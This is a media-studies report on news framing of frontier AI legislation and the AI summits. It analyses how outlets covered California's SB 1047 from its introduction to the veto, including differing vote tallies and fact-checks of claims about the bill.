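# How the news has covered frontier AI laws and the international AI summits

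## What a news frame is and how coverage of AI policy can be studied

Since 2023, governments have written laws for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and ministers and company executives have met at a series of international AI summits. Most people learn about these laws and summits from news reports rather than the official texts, and reporters decide which parts of a long bill or a two-day meeting deserve a headline. Scholars of political communication study these decisions as framing.

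A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Laws usually define frontier models by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the law applies, such as 10^26 operations. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought such models to public attention. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared coverage from the six months before and after the launch and found that media attention rose tenfold and that AI became more closely associated with danger. Officials feared that stronger models could help people mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and some researchers warned that developers might lose control of them. In planning the first summit, Britain limited the subject to the safety of broadly adaptable models at the research frontier, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief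 Part 1*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. The European Union had started work in 2021 on a law covering AI systems of all kinds. Its negotiators later added rules for general-purpose AI models, the law's term for models that can perform many tasks and that other companies can build into their products.

The summits produce non-binding declarations, not laws, and each government can decide whether to sign. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, recounts that China signed at Bletchley Park, did not sign at Seoul, and signed again in Paris.

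| Law or summit | What it is | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | EU-wide law on AI, with separate rules for general-purpose models | Proposal April 2021; Parliament's vote 13 March 2024; in force 1 August 2024; general-purpose rules apply from 2 August 2025 |
| Bletchley Park summit | First AI summit, in Britain | 1–2 November 2023 |
| SB 1047 | California bill on safety duties for developers of the largest models | Introduction February 2024; governor's veto 29 September 2024 |
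| Seoul summit | Second summit, with Britain as co-chair | 21–22 May 2024 |
| Paris summit | Third summit | 10–11 February 2025 |
| SB 53 | Narrower California law on frontier developers | Governor's signature 29 September 2025 |
| RAISE Act | New York law on frontier developers | Legislature's vote June 2025; governor's signature December 2025 |
| New Delhi summit | Fourth summit | February 2026 |

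### What a frame is

Most research on news framing starts from a definition by the American political scientist Robert Entman. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) wrote that people who frame a subject "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning easier to notice, find meaningful and remember. The selection favours a particular definition of the problem, account of its cause, moral judgment or remedy, and often several of these. His example is American foreign news during the cold war. Reporters picked out certain civil wars as problems, identified communist rebels as the cause, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side.

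What a writer leaves out matters as much as what they include. Entman describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72 percent chose the certain option. When the experimenters said instead that 400 people would die under that option, 22 percent chose it.

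That experiment changes the wording but keeps the facts the same, which researchers call equivalency framing. They distinguish it from emphasis framing, in which writers stress different considerations about the same issue. Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Computational frame analysis revisited* that strictly equivalent wordings cannot cover the range of what journalists do. Reporters frame AI laws mostly through emphasis, so two accurate stories about the same bill can share almost no facts.

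Arguments over AI often use the innovation-versus-safety frame, which treats protection from AI risk and technical or economic progress as a trade-off. *Multifocal analysis of narratives and representations of the European AI Act* (Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez, 2026) describes the public consultation that the European Commission held before drafting the Act, in which civil society favoured strict rules and technology companies wanted to avoid excessive regulation that might hinder innovation. A reporter who builds a story on that opposition is using this frame. In Entman's terms, the frame defines the problem as how much of one to give up for the other, blames the overreaching regulator or the reckless company, treats moderation as morally right, and makes a compromise bill the natural remedy. It leaves out the possibility that a particular rule barely slows progress, or that customers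 take up a technology sooner when they trust it.

Entman warned that journalists can follow the rules of objective reporting and still convey one dominant framing. For example, a story may quote a worried senator and a worried investor who disagree, but if both talk about the same trade-off, the reader gets two opinions within a single frame. Entman also noted that a frame's presence in a text does not guarantee that it influences the audience, so researchers cannot determine what the public came to believe by studying coverage alone.

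### Issue frame and strategy frame

A second distinction, between issue frames and strategy frames, applies to coverage of all kinds of politics. An issue frame centres on what a policy would do, whom it covers and the arguments for and against it. A strategy frame treats politics as a contest and centres on who is winning and on each side's tactics and motives. Cappella and Jamieson made the distinction famous in *Spiral of Cynicism* (1997). They compared people who followed strategy-heavy news with people who followed news about the issues, and concluded that strategy coverage feeds cynicism about politics. Their two test cases were a mayoral race in Philadelphia and the national debate on health care reform, so the idea has been applied to legislation as well as elections from early on. Later researchers disagree about how strong the effect is.

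Scholars also disagree about what to count. Aalberg, Strömbäck and de Vreese (2012), in *The framing of politics as strategy and game*, reviewed the field and found the same terms used for different things. They proposed separating a game frame (winners, losers, polls and likely outcomes) from a narrower strategy frame (motives, tactics and personal style). The evidence for harm is better for the narrower strategy frame. Because stories about a bill tend to mix the vote count with the motives behind it, "strategy frame" covers both in the following chapters.

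An invented bill shows the difference. Suppose a state senate passes a measure, sponsored by a Senator Ashford, that obliges any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a safety plan and to report serious accidents within ten days. One newspaper might open like this:

> The state senate passed a bill on Tuesday that would require companies training the largest AI models to publish safety plans and report serious accidents within ten days.

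Another might write:

> Senator Ashford dealt Silicon Valley its first defeat of the year on Tuesday, forcing her AI bill through the state senate after a month of lobbying that split her own party.

Both sentences could be accurate. A reader of the first learns roughly whom the bill covers and what they would have to do. A reader of the second learns who won and how hard the fight was, but not whether the bill bans a product or requires a form. The second may still contain news that the first lacks, since a split in the governing party can affect whether the bill survives.

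The innovation-versus-safety frame can appear in either version. If the first sentence also included "in a test of whether the state can make AI safer without driving its makers away", it would still be an issue opening, but it would now imply a trade-off. A report can therefore cover the substance of a policy in detail and still rest on an unexamined assumption about what that substance is.

The amount of strategy coverage a researcher finds depends partly on how they count it. Some researchers record only whether a frame is present. Under the coding instructions by Aalberg and her colleagues, a story counts as containing the language of sport or war if it uses a word such as "battle" or "fight" even once. Other researchers ask which frame dominates the story, judging mainly by space and giving extra weight to the headline and opening. By that stricter test, the studies that Aalberg and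 her colleagues reviewed found that the game or strategy frame dominated 67 percent of American and 50 percent of Swedish newspaper stories about elections, and 53 to 66 percent of stories in Belgium, Britain, Norway and Spain. Because these figures are for election campaigns, they offer no baseline for coverage of a state AI bill, let alone a summit.

### How researchers code frames

To quantify frames, researchers code texts, which means they write rules for recognising each frame and apply them to every article. Kunjar and colleagues followed the usual steps in their study of American news coverage of the 2022 mpox epidemic. They collected 3,314 articles, and two of the team closely read a random 100 of the relevant ones and wrote a codebook of seven frames, spelling out Entman's four elements for each. The two then labelled 100 articles for the presence of every frame and compared results.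 After two rounds they agreed on about 95 percent of labels. Two people would agree on some labels by chance, so researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement. A kappa above 0.6 generally counts as reasonably reliable, and in this study it was 0.84.

Agreement between coders does not prove that they read the text correctly. Kunjar and colleagues repeat an old warning about "coder frames", the danger that a researcher's first impressions determine what they see in later articles. For example, a team that expects hype will be inclined to find it.

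Hand coding is slow, so many studies now use language models to code articles and check a sample by hand. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) labelled 300 articles themselves to test whether OpenAI's GPT-4o could identify reports of AI's effects on people and society. It scored 0.82 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match, and they then used it to sort the remaining 31,000 or so articles. Frames are harder to identify than topics. On the mpox articles, human coders consistently did better than the generative models that Kunjar and colleagues tested, and smaller, older kinds of model sometimes did better than them too.

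Automated coding can also misidentify who is speaking. Researchers say that a person or group has standing when journalists treat them as a participant in the debate and not merely as a subject of it. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (2025), coded Swiss, German, British and American articles by hand and by machine. The automated count exaggerated the role of politicians because it included every politician named, whether or not they had said anything. That error could be large in coverage of laws, which names legislators often.

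### Caution and innovation in 12,924 articles

The most useful large study for this report is Piper and Pearman's *The Many Morals of AI* (2026). It examines whether newspapers in different parts of the world draw different lessons from AI, using twelve English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The North American outlets were *The Wall Street Journal*, *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and Canada's *Globe and Mail*. A search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" between January 2022 and 9 September 2024 produced 48,201 articles, of which 8,924 were actually about AI. For comparison, Piper and Pearman added 4,000 of the rejected articles, 1,000 from each region, bringing the total to 12,924.

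Piper and Pearman then had two language models, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, state the moral of each article in one sentence and reduce that sentence to a few keywords. They sorted the most common keywords into a caution list of thirteen, including risk, safety, privacy, accountability and trust, and an innovation list of ten, including progress, growth, efficiency and opportunity. An article could fall under both lists or neither.

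North American articles about AI were more likely than those from elsewhere to carry a cautionary moral, by 15.1 percentage points. Much of this gap seems to reflect the outlets' more negative coverage overall rather than a particular worry about AI. The models also rated each article as positive, neutral or negative, and the predicted chance of a negative rating was 33.1 percent for the North American outlets' AI articles and 40.8 percent for their comparison articles. For AI articles from other regions, it was between 12.8 and 14.7 percent. When Piper and Pearman controlled for sentiment, in effect comparing articles with the same rating, the gap in cautionary morals shrank to 5.0 points. It stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out each newspaper in turn, so no single newspaper accounted for the remaining gap.

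A cautious tone in coverage of AI laws may reflect a general habit of negative news. An ominous article in an American paper about an unregulated industry, or about a regulation, is therefore weak evidence that the paper has a view on AI in particular. Comparing the article with the paper's coverage of banking or housing bills in the same month would help show whether it treats AI differently.

The direction of the drop is more reliable than its size. Under the sentiment prompts in the study's appendix, the models judged how a story portrays AI, not how negative it is overall. They did the same for the comparison articles, where AI was at most a side matter. An article that portrays AI badly will tend to end in a warning, so part of the fall from 15.1 to 5.0 may come from measuring nearly the same thing twice. Piper and Pearman caution that observational data of this kind cannot establish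 causation.

The study also has limits as evidence about policy coverage. Its data end twenty days before the veto of SB 1047, so they also miss the Paris and New Delhi summits and the passage of the two later state laws. It includes no British or continental European outlets. Language models did the coding, and although human raters judged most of the keywords at least moderately relevant, the two models' rankings of the ten most common keywords overlapped only modestly (0.32, where 1 means identical). The caution list is so broad that an article praising a company for its transparency would count as cautionary, and one praising a bill might too. The method also doesn't distinguish issue frames from strategy frames.

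### Five questions for reading a report

Researchers have systematically studied the coverage of only some of the laws and summits. Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez, for instance, gathered 306 items on the AI Act from four Spanish newspapers. For the other laws and summits, one can read a few reports closely, but this is useful only if the reader looks for the same things each time. According to *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse*, a 2026 journal article, critics have long complained that when researchers derive new frames from each set of texts, nobody can replicate or compare the results. Asking the same five questions of every report reduces that problem.

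1. Who or what is the subject of the headline?
2. Whom does the reporter quote first?
3. Which provisions and thresholds does the reporter state?
4. Does the reporter check disputed factual claims?
5. Whom does the reporter name as winner or loser?

The headline comes first because it does much to settle what kind of story this is, which is why Aalberg and her colleagues gave it extra weight. "Governor vetoes AI bill" and "Large AI models escape safety tests" could head the same article. The second question is a rough test of standing, and it requires an actual quotation, which avoids the error in Zai and colleagues' automated count. There is some reason to expect companies to be quoted near the top. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, reports that in a 2018 study of British media, 33 percent of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice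 the share from universities. Sources seem to affect tone as well. *Disappointment or hype?*, a content analysis of three American dailies, found that coverage was generally cautious but more positive where only developers or vendors discussed their own tools.

The third question is the most direct test of an issue frame. A report that doesn't state which companies a frontier law covers leaves out the fact most readers would need to judge complaints about the law. The fourth concerns talking points, which are short claims or phrases that a company, campaign or government prepares for others to repeat. If an opponent says that a bill would send developers to prison and a sponsor denies it, a reporter can provide balance by printing both statements, but has to read the bill to check the claim. Predictions are harder to check, since nobody can look up whether a law will drive companies out of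 a state, but a reporter can still ask what the prediction is based on. The last question concerns the strategy frame and also applies to summits, where the supposed winner may be a host country or a prime minister.

For each event, the aim is to read four to six news reports in full, from a wire agency, a national newspaper, a policy outlet and a technology outlet. Wire reports reach readers beyond the agency's own site because other papers reprint them. The sample favours national titles, which may skew the results. *Locals Don't Play Games*, a 2026 conference paper on American newspapers, argues that the nationalisation of news has exposed readers to more game and strategy framing.

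Reading half a dozen articles can establish that a national newspaper printed a false claim without checking it, because one example is enough. It cannot show that most newspapers did so, or that the practice grew between one summit and the next. The selection also depends on which articles a search returns and which are behind a paywall. With only one reader, there is no second coder to disagree, so the risk of coder frames is highest. This report therefore takes percentages and trends only from studies that counted articles.

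## California's SB 1047 in 2024: how the fight was reported from introduction to veto

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. Both houses of the California legislature had passed it by the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September. By then Elon Musk and many Hollywood actors had publicly supported the bill, and Nancy Pelosi and OpenAI had publicly opposed it, which gave reporters much to cover besides its text.

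### What the final bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing for that training cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (adjusted it with additional data) came under the bill if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. By 2027 a state agency was to start updating the compute thresholds every year, while the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

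The bill concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight, if a person doing the same thing would be committing a serious crime, and other harms of similar severity. The term excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

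Developers of covered models would have had to:

- write a safety and security protocol before training began, publish a redacted copy, and show the attorney general the full version on request;
- take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and keep a model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing it;
- be able to shut down training and every copy of the model under their control;
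- hire an outside auditor each year from 2026 to check that they were complying;
- report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours;
- let employees take safety concerns to the state without retaliation.

The attorney general could sue. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. So a first penalty for a model just above the cost threshold could reach about $10 million.

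The bill also contained a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to computing power. An earlier version of *SB 1047* would have had the state commission consultants to create the cluster. Under the final text, a consortium would only have designed a framework for it, and only if the legislature later funded the work.

Wiener made his best-known concessions in August, after criticism from AI companies. LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, a log of the bill's versions, lists amended texts dated 19 and 22 August. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, a proposed regulator that could have charged fees. An existing agency would write the rules, and a nine-member board would approve them. The amendments also removed the penalty of perjury and limited the attorney general's power to sue. Developers would have to take "reasonable care", a standard from negligence law,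 rather than provide the "reasonable assurance" required in earlier drafts.

### One vote, six tallies

The Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), the official record of the Assembly vote on 28 August, lists 48 members in favour and 16 against. The other 13 of the 77 members who had answered that morning's roll call did not vote on the bill. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments the next day.

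Reporters published at least four other vote counts, and Wiener's office published a fifth. Ghaffary (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’ passes*, a Bloomberg story that Fortune carried, gave 41–9, as did the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *AI Public Safety Risk Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2024) gave 41–7, and Campus Technology's *California Passes AI Safety Legislation, Awaits Governor's Signature* (2024) gave 45–15. CalMatters (2024), a nonprofit news site covering state politics, gave 48–15. The press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, gave 49–15.

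The most likely reason the tallies differ is timing. Their totals range from 48 to 64 votes, as they would if members kept adding their names after reporters had filed. A single member switching from yes to no would turn the press release's 49–15 into the official 48–16, and the same day's journal shows members changing their votes on other bills. A month later, Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI* still gave the early figure of 41–9.

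These small errors may have affected how reporters described the vote. A bill needs 41 votes in the 80-seat Assembly, so a reporter who saw the early count would think that SB 1047 had barely passed. The Associated Press (AP) wrote that it "squeaked by" in *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*, which ABC News ran. Campus Technology wrote that lawmakers approved it "overwhelmingly". Silicon UK's *California Governor Vetoes AI Safety Bill* went further, calling the vote nearly unanimous in both houses. In fact, the Assembly members who voted split three to one in favor, which is a comfortable margin but not nearly unanimous.

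By September the bill was getting unusual attention for state legislation. Andrews, in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, described it as the state's most-watched AI bill, and KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, observed that narrower AI bills had received much less publicity. It is harder to establish how the coverage grew. One possible sequence is that the general press ignored the February introduction, technology and policy outlets took up the bill in early summer, and national newspapers followed in August. KQED reported that Newsom was already answering questions about the bill in May, which is consistent with that sequence but also with several others. Only a count of dated articles from February to July could settle the question.

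### Reports of the vote and the veto

Reuters covered the Assembly vote in *Contentious California AI bill passes legislature, awaits governor's signature* (Tong, 2024). The table compares five full reports of the vote with two of the veto: AP's, which ABC News ran as *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*, and the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

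| Event | Report | Headline | First person quoted | Models covered, as reported | Main duties reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | Tong (Reuters) | "Contentious California AI bill passes legislature, awaits governor's signature" | Martin Casado, venture capitalist, against | Cost over $100 million, or a set amount of computing power | Testing, shutdown, audits, whistleblower protection |
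| Vote | ABC News (AP) | "California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models" | Devon Mathis, Republican Assembly member, for | Over $100 million "in data" | Testing, public safety protocols |
| Vote | Los Angeles Times | "AI safety bill passes California Legislature" | Wiener, for | "Future advanced AI models" | Safety plans, liability |
| Vote | Ghaffary (Bloomberg) | "Landmark bill … passes a critical hurdle in California" | Wiener, for | Over $100 million to train or $10 million to fine-tune | Reasonable care, shutdown, outside testing, whistleblower protection |
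| Vote | CalMatters | Summary line: a bill requiring tests of large AI systems clears the legislature | Wiener, for | $100 million to train or $10 million to modify | Testing for specified dangers |
| Veto | ABC News (AP) | "California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures" | Newsom | High computing power and over $100 million | Testing, public safety protocols, whistleblower protection |
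| Veto | Los Angeles Times | "Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley" | Newsom | "Advanced AI models" | Safety plans, liability, shutdown |

The headlines are mostly plain. Their subjects are the bill, the state or the governor, and no headline in the table names a winner, although the Los Angeles Times described the bill in terms of who opposed it when Newsom vetoed it.

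Four of the five vote reports quote a supporter first, which is unexpected given the heavy use of industry sources found in earlier studies of AI news. Tong's Reuters report is the exception. Her second paragraph opened with technology companies' complaint that the bill could drive AI firms from the state. She paraphrased Wiener's reasons for the bill but directly quoted only Casado, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who hoped for a veto.

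Wiener was prominent partly because of his press office. Bloomberg, AP, the Los Angeles Times and Andrews all printed a sentence from his release: "Innovation and safety can go hand in hand—and California is leading the way". With this talking point, Wiener denied that California had to choose between safety and progress, but he also kept the argument on whether it had to. CalMatters instead quoted the next sentence of the release.

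Reporters did worse on the bill's scope. Of the seven reports, only AP's account of the veto stated both conditions and said that a model had to meet both. Tong joined them with "or". The difference matters because, as computing gets cheaper, a model could pass 10^26 operations for less than $100 million and stay outside the bill. AP's account of the vote had described the $100 million as the cost of data, but the bill counted the cost of computing power. Bloomberg and CalMatters gave both dollar figures but no compute threshold. The Los Angeles Times gave no threshold in either story, so its readers could not tell whether the bill covered a two-person startup.

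The coverage also contained errors about the bill's duties. Ghaffary reported that companies would have to submit their models to third-party testing. In fact, companies would have assessed their own models, and outside auditors would have checked whether the companies were following the law, as Tong correctly reported. Khari Johnson of CalMatters described the dangers most concretely, explaining in the third paragraph that companies above the threshold would test whether a model could enable attacks on infrastructure or the development of chemical, biological, radioactive or nuclear weapons. None of the seven reports mentioned CalCompute, the bill's proposed computing cluster. The omission is defensible because the cluster had no funding, but CalCompute was also the part of the bill that fitted worst with a story about safety against innovation.

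Reporters usually set one side's statement on a disputed claim beside the other's. Johnson went a little further than most. After Meta, Facebook's parent company, predicted that the bill would stifle AI development in California, he reported Wiener's reply that critics had made similar predictions about the state's 2018 laws on net neutrality and data privacy, and that businesses had not left. But the article contains no independent check of Wiener's account.

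### A bill that divided its natural allies

Much of the reporting covered who supported the bill and who opposed it. Bloomberg Law's *California Passes AI Safety Bill That Divided Tech Leaders* (2024) put the split in its headline. Wiener was a San Francisco Democrat, and his opponents included the city's mayor, London Breed, as well as Pelosi, who represented the city in Congress, and the Silicon Valley congressman Ro Khanna. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported it, and Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, leaned in favour.

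Some of this coverage usefully showed readers that the dispute did not follow party lines and that people who knew the technology well disagreed about the bill. It was also relevant to the outcome, which depended on Newsom's decision. He told the Los Angeles Times in September that SB 1047 was the rare kind of bill where "it depends on who the last person on the call was", so a reporter who wrote only about its provisions would have missed part of the story.

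But the famous names took up space, and reporters often left out the details that would have made them informative. Four of the five reports on the vote mentioned Pelosi, who had no vote on a state bill. The five reports quoted only two state legislators between them, Wiener and Mathis, and none explained why any of the 16 Assembly members who opposed the bill had done so.

Musk called the decision "a tough call" but thought California should probably pass the bill, and Ghaffary described his support as unexpected. Reporters identified him as the head of Tesla, SpaceX or Twitter, as the owner of X, and as a co-founder of OpenAI. Of the seven reports, only Tong's mentioned that he ran his own AI company, xAI, which was arguably the most relevant fact about him. Readers could take it as a sign that his support was sincere, since the bill might bind his own company, or as a reason to be suspicious,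 since it would bind his competitors too.

Anthropic's position was hard to classify as support or opposition. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". AP reported that the company supported the bill. Ghaffary wrote that it "cautiously supported" the bill and had warmed to it after Wiener adopted several of the company's suggested amendments. Tong added that Anthropic still found some aspects concerning or ambiguous. The Los Angeles Times listed the company among the bill's supporters but explained later in the same article that the letter did not endorse the bill. Ghaffary's and Tong's descriptions are the closest to the letter.

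News outlets quoted different parts of a letter to Wiener in which OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, opposed the bill. The Los Angeles Times quoted his argument that the federal government should regulate frontier models and that a patchwork of state laws would be worse. Michigan Public (2024), a public radio network, quoted his warning that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers to leave California. The first argument is about which government should act, and someone who wants strict rules could accept it. The second is about the harm Kwon expected from the bill. Readers who saw only one passage would come away with a different idea of what OpenAI wanted than readers who saw only the other.

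Coverage of the Hollywood letter is the clearest example of how some details took space from others. More than 125 actors, producers, musicians and others urged Newsom to sign the bill, including Mark Hamill, Pedro Pascal and Shonda Rhimes. In its veto story, the Los Angeles Times named six signatories, quoted the letter's appeal to resist "a few Silicon Valley giants", and described an AI-generated rock song that an industry group had released against the bill. The letter was news, and entertainment is a local industry for the newspaper, but the article left out the bill's $100 million threshold.

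The coverage focused on the contest and mostly left out the disagreement over what a law of this kind should regulate. Of the five reports on the vote, only AP's included the companies' complaint that the bill targeted AI developers rather than the people who use AI to do harm. A month later, Newsom gave a closely related reason for his veto.

### The veto message and its summaries

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, his letter to the state senate, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by the cost and amount of computation that went into them rather than by the risks they pose. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law focused on the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the model in a high-risk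 setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

The bill's text supports the first complaint. The state agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but the $100 million floor would have remained, so no regulation could have covered a dangerous model that cost less than that to train. The second complaint is half right. A model's size would have triggered the duties regardless of its use, but the duties concerned critical harm, and a developer would not have had to certify every routine task that customers gave the model. In a statement from his office, Wiener complained that the governor was faulting the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Those two criticisms can be consistent if one thinks size is a poor guide to danger, although Newsom did not say how he would identify dangerous small models.

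Newsom also rejected some of the opposition's arguments. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", particularly if Congress did nothing. OpenAI had argued nearly the opposite, that the matter should be left to the federal government. Newsom mentioned the danger of curtailing innovation, but did not repeat the prediction that companies would leave the state.

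The Los Angeles Times explained the objection best. It wrote that Newsom feared a false sense of security because the bill covered only large and expensive models and not smaller, specialised ones, and then quoted the passage about high-risk settings. Both complaints, with the reasoning, appeared by the fifth paragraph. The Hill quoted the argument about smaller models, and Engadget quoted the one about high-risk settings.

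AP's account led with economics. Before turning to the veto message, it quoted Newsom's remark at a conference earlier in September that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry". It then attributed to him the view that rigid requirements could have hurt California's AI companies. AP quoted his objection about high-risk settings only after that, and it left out his argument about smaller models. CNN (2024) carried a Reuters story that opened by reporting that Newsom vetoed the bill after technology companies complained it would hold back innovation and push AI firms out of California. A hurried reader could easily mistake the companies' reason for Newsom's.

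Some journalists presented the veto as a victory for the industry. The clearest example is the headline of ITPro's *California’s AI bill is dead in the water*, which added that "big tech can breathe a sigh of relief" and gave no other view of the veto. The article itself also reported Newsom's view that the bill lacked nuance and focused too heavily on larger models. AP called the veto "another win" for big technology companies and AI developers without attributing the judgment to anyone, but only well after quoting Newsom's reasons.

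The judgment itself was reasonable. CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, thanked Newsom in a statement the same day, and the nonprofit Accountable Tech called the veto a "massive giveaway" to the big companies, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). AP supported its phrase by reporting that many companies had lobbied on AI bills for a year and that two other proposals they opposed had died in August.

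A governor's veto letter is also a political document, and a reporter who only summarises it, however well, takes the governor at his word. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that outside experts would help the state design better safeguards. The Los Angeles Times described them as leaders in the field. AP, which paid attention to the political contest over the bill, named one of them, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and reported that she had opposed it. That fact helps readers judge Newsom's stated reasons for the veto.

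## Which claims about SB 1047 reached the news, and were they true?

In most reports of the vote and the veto, reporters quoted rival claims about SB 1047 without saying which were true. Many of these claims were about what the bill required, so reporters could have checked them against its text. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), published by the Washington think tank Brookings two days before the veto, covers four claims that opponents often repeated: that developers would have to guarantee their models' safety, that they could go to jail for honest mistakes, that a compulsory "kill switch" would end open models (those that anyone can download and modify), and that the bill covered startups and academics.

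Whether a claim about SB 1047 was true can depend on its date, because the bill was amended several times. LegiScan lists amended texts from 5 June, 20 June and 3 July, and the two from August. In mid-August, Ro Khanna and other members of Congress complained that the bill made firms adhere to guidance from a federal standards agency. *Lies and deception*, an article by Shakeel Hashim and Lovely in the newsletter Transformer, counted this among the "lies" and quoted a co-sponsor's denial. The co-sponsor was right about the August bill, but the early June text had required developers to implement such guidance. Amendments later that month required them only to consider it. The members of Congress may have read an old draft.

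### Proof of safety

On 19 June, Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that led the campaign against the bill, published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview with its partner Anjney Midha. Midha (2024) said developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for the dangerous purposes the bill listed, and called this an impossible standard. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* used the word "guarantee". According to Brookings, Caltech researchers who opposed the bill called the required degree of confidence "virtually impossible".

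The bill's text when Midha spoke required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". So the claim was false, but the draft had a related problem. A developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by showing, before training began, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. CalChamber objected that nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which favoured the bill, also found the exemption confusing and removed it. The R Street letter was about this exemption, which was optional and itself required only reasonable assurance.

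Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a better objection in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. The bill defined "reasonable assurance" only by what it did not mean, so a company could fairly worry about how a court would interpret it.

Some journalists reported the bill's actual standard. Goldman's (2024) Fortune report of 15 July, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, quoted the bill's test, which barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm". Garrison Lovely's (2024) article for the left-wing magazine The Nation, *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, contrasted the definition of reasonable assurance with the investors' claim. heise online's *Godmother of AI worries about Californian AI law* relayed Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's argument that developers cannot rule out every conceivable misuse.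 A reader could easily conclude from this that the bill required them to.

Brookings thinks the false claim probably contributed to the August change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". It considers the new standard less demanding but more predictable, because courts have applied it for centuries. The technology trade group NetChoice and its allies still raised the objection in their *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024). They acknowledged that supporters had amended the bill in good faith, but quoted the members of Congress, who thought it "difficult if not impossible to certify certain outcomes".

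### Jail for honest mistakes

The startup incubator Y Combinator organised a letter against the bill, and about 140 startups signed it. Politico's California newsletter reported the letter on 21 June in *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). The signatories warned that, because of the bill's perjury clause, developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of what they had built.

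The June text did require a senior officer to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying. But in California a person commits perjury only by wilfully stating something they know to be false, so an officer who honestly misjudged a model would have committed no crime. Y Combinator's version didn't mention that the officer had to lie. Two days earlier, the introduction to Midha's interview had put the point more accurately, warning of jail for "misrepresenting a model's capabilities". The venture capital industry's association, NVCA, used nearly the same words in its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024).

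Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* and Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024) quoted the passage. On 1 July, Wiener (2024) called it "categorically false" in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* and explained that good-faith mistakes and wrong predictions are not perjury. Two weeks later, Goldman mentioned Wiener's letter and the perjury clause in her report but did not explain what perjury is, so a reader could finish the article believing that a wrong prediction would be a crime.

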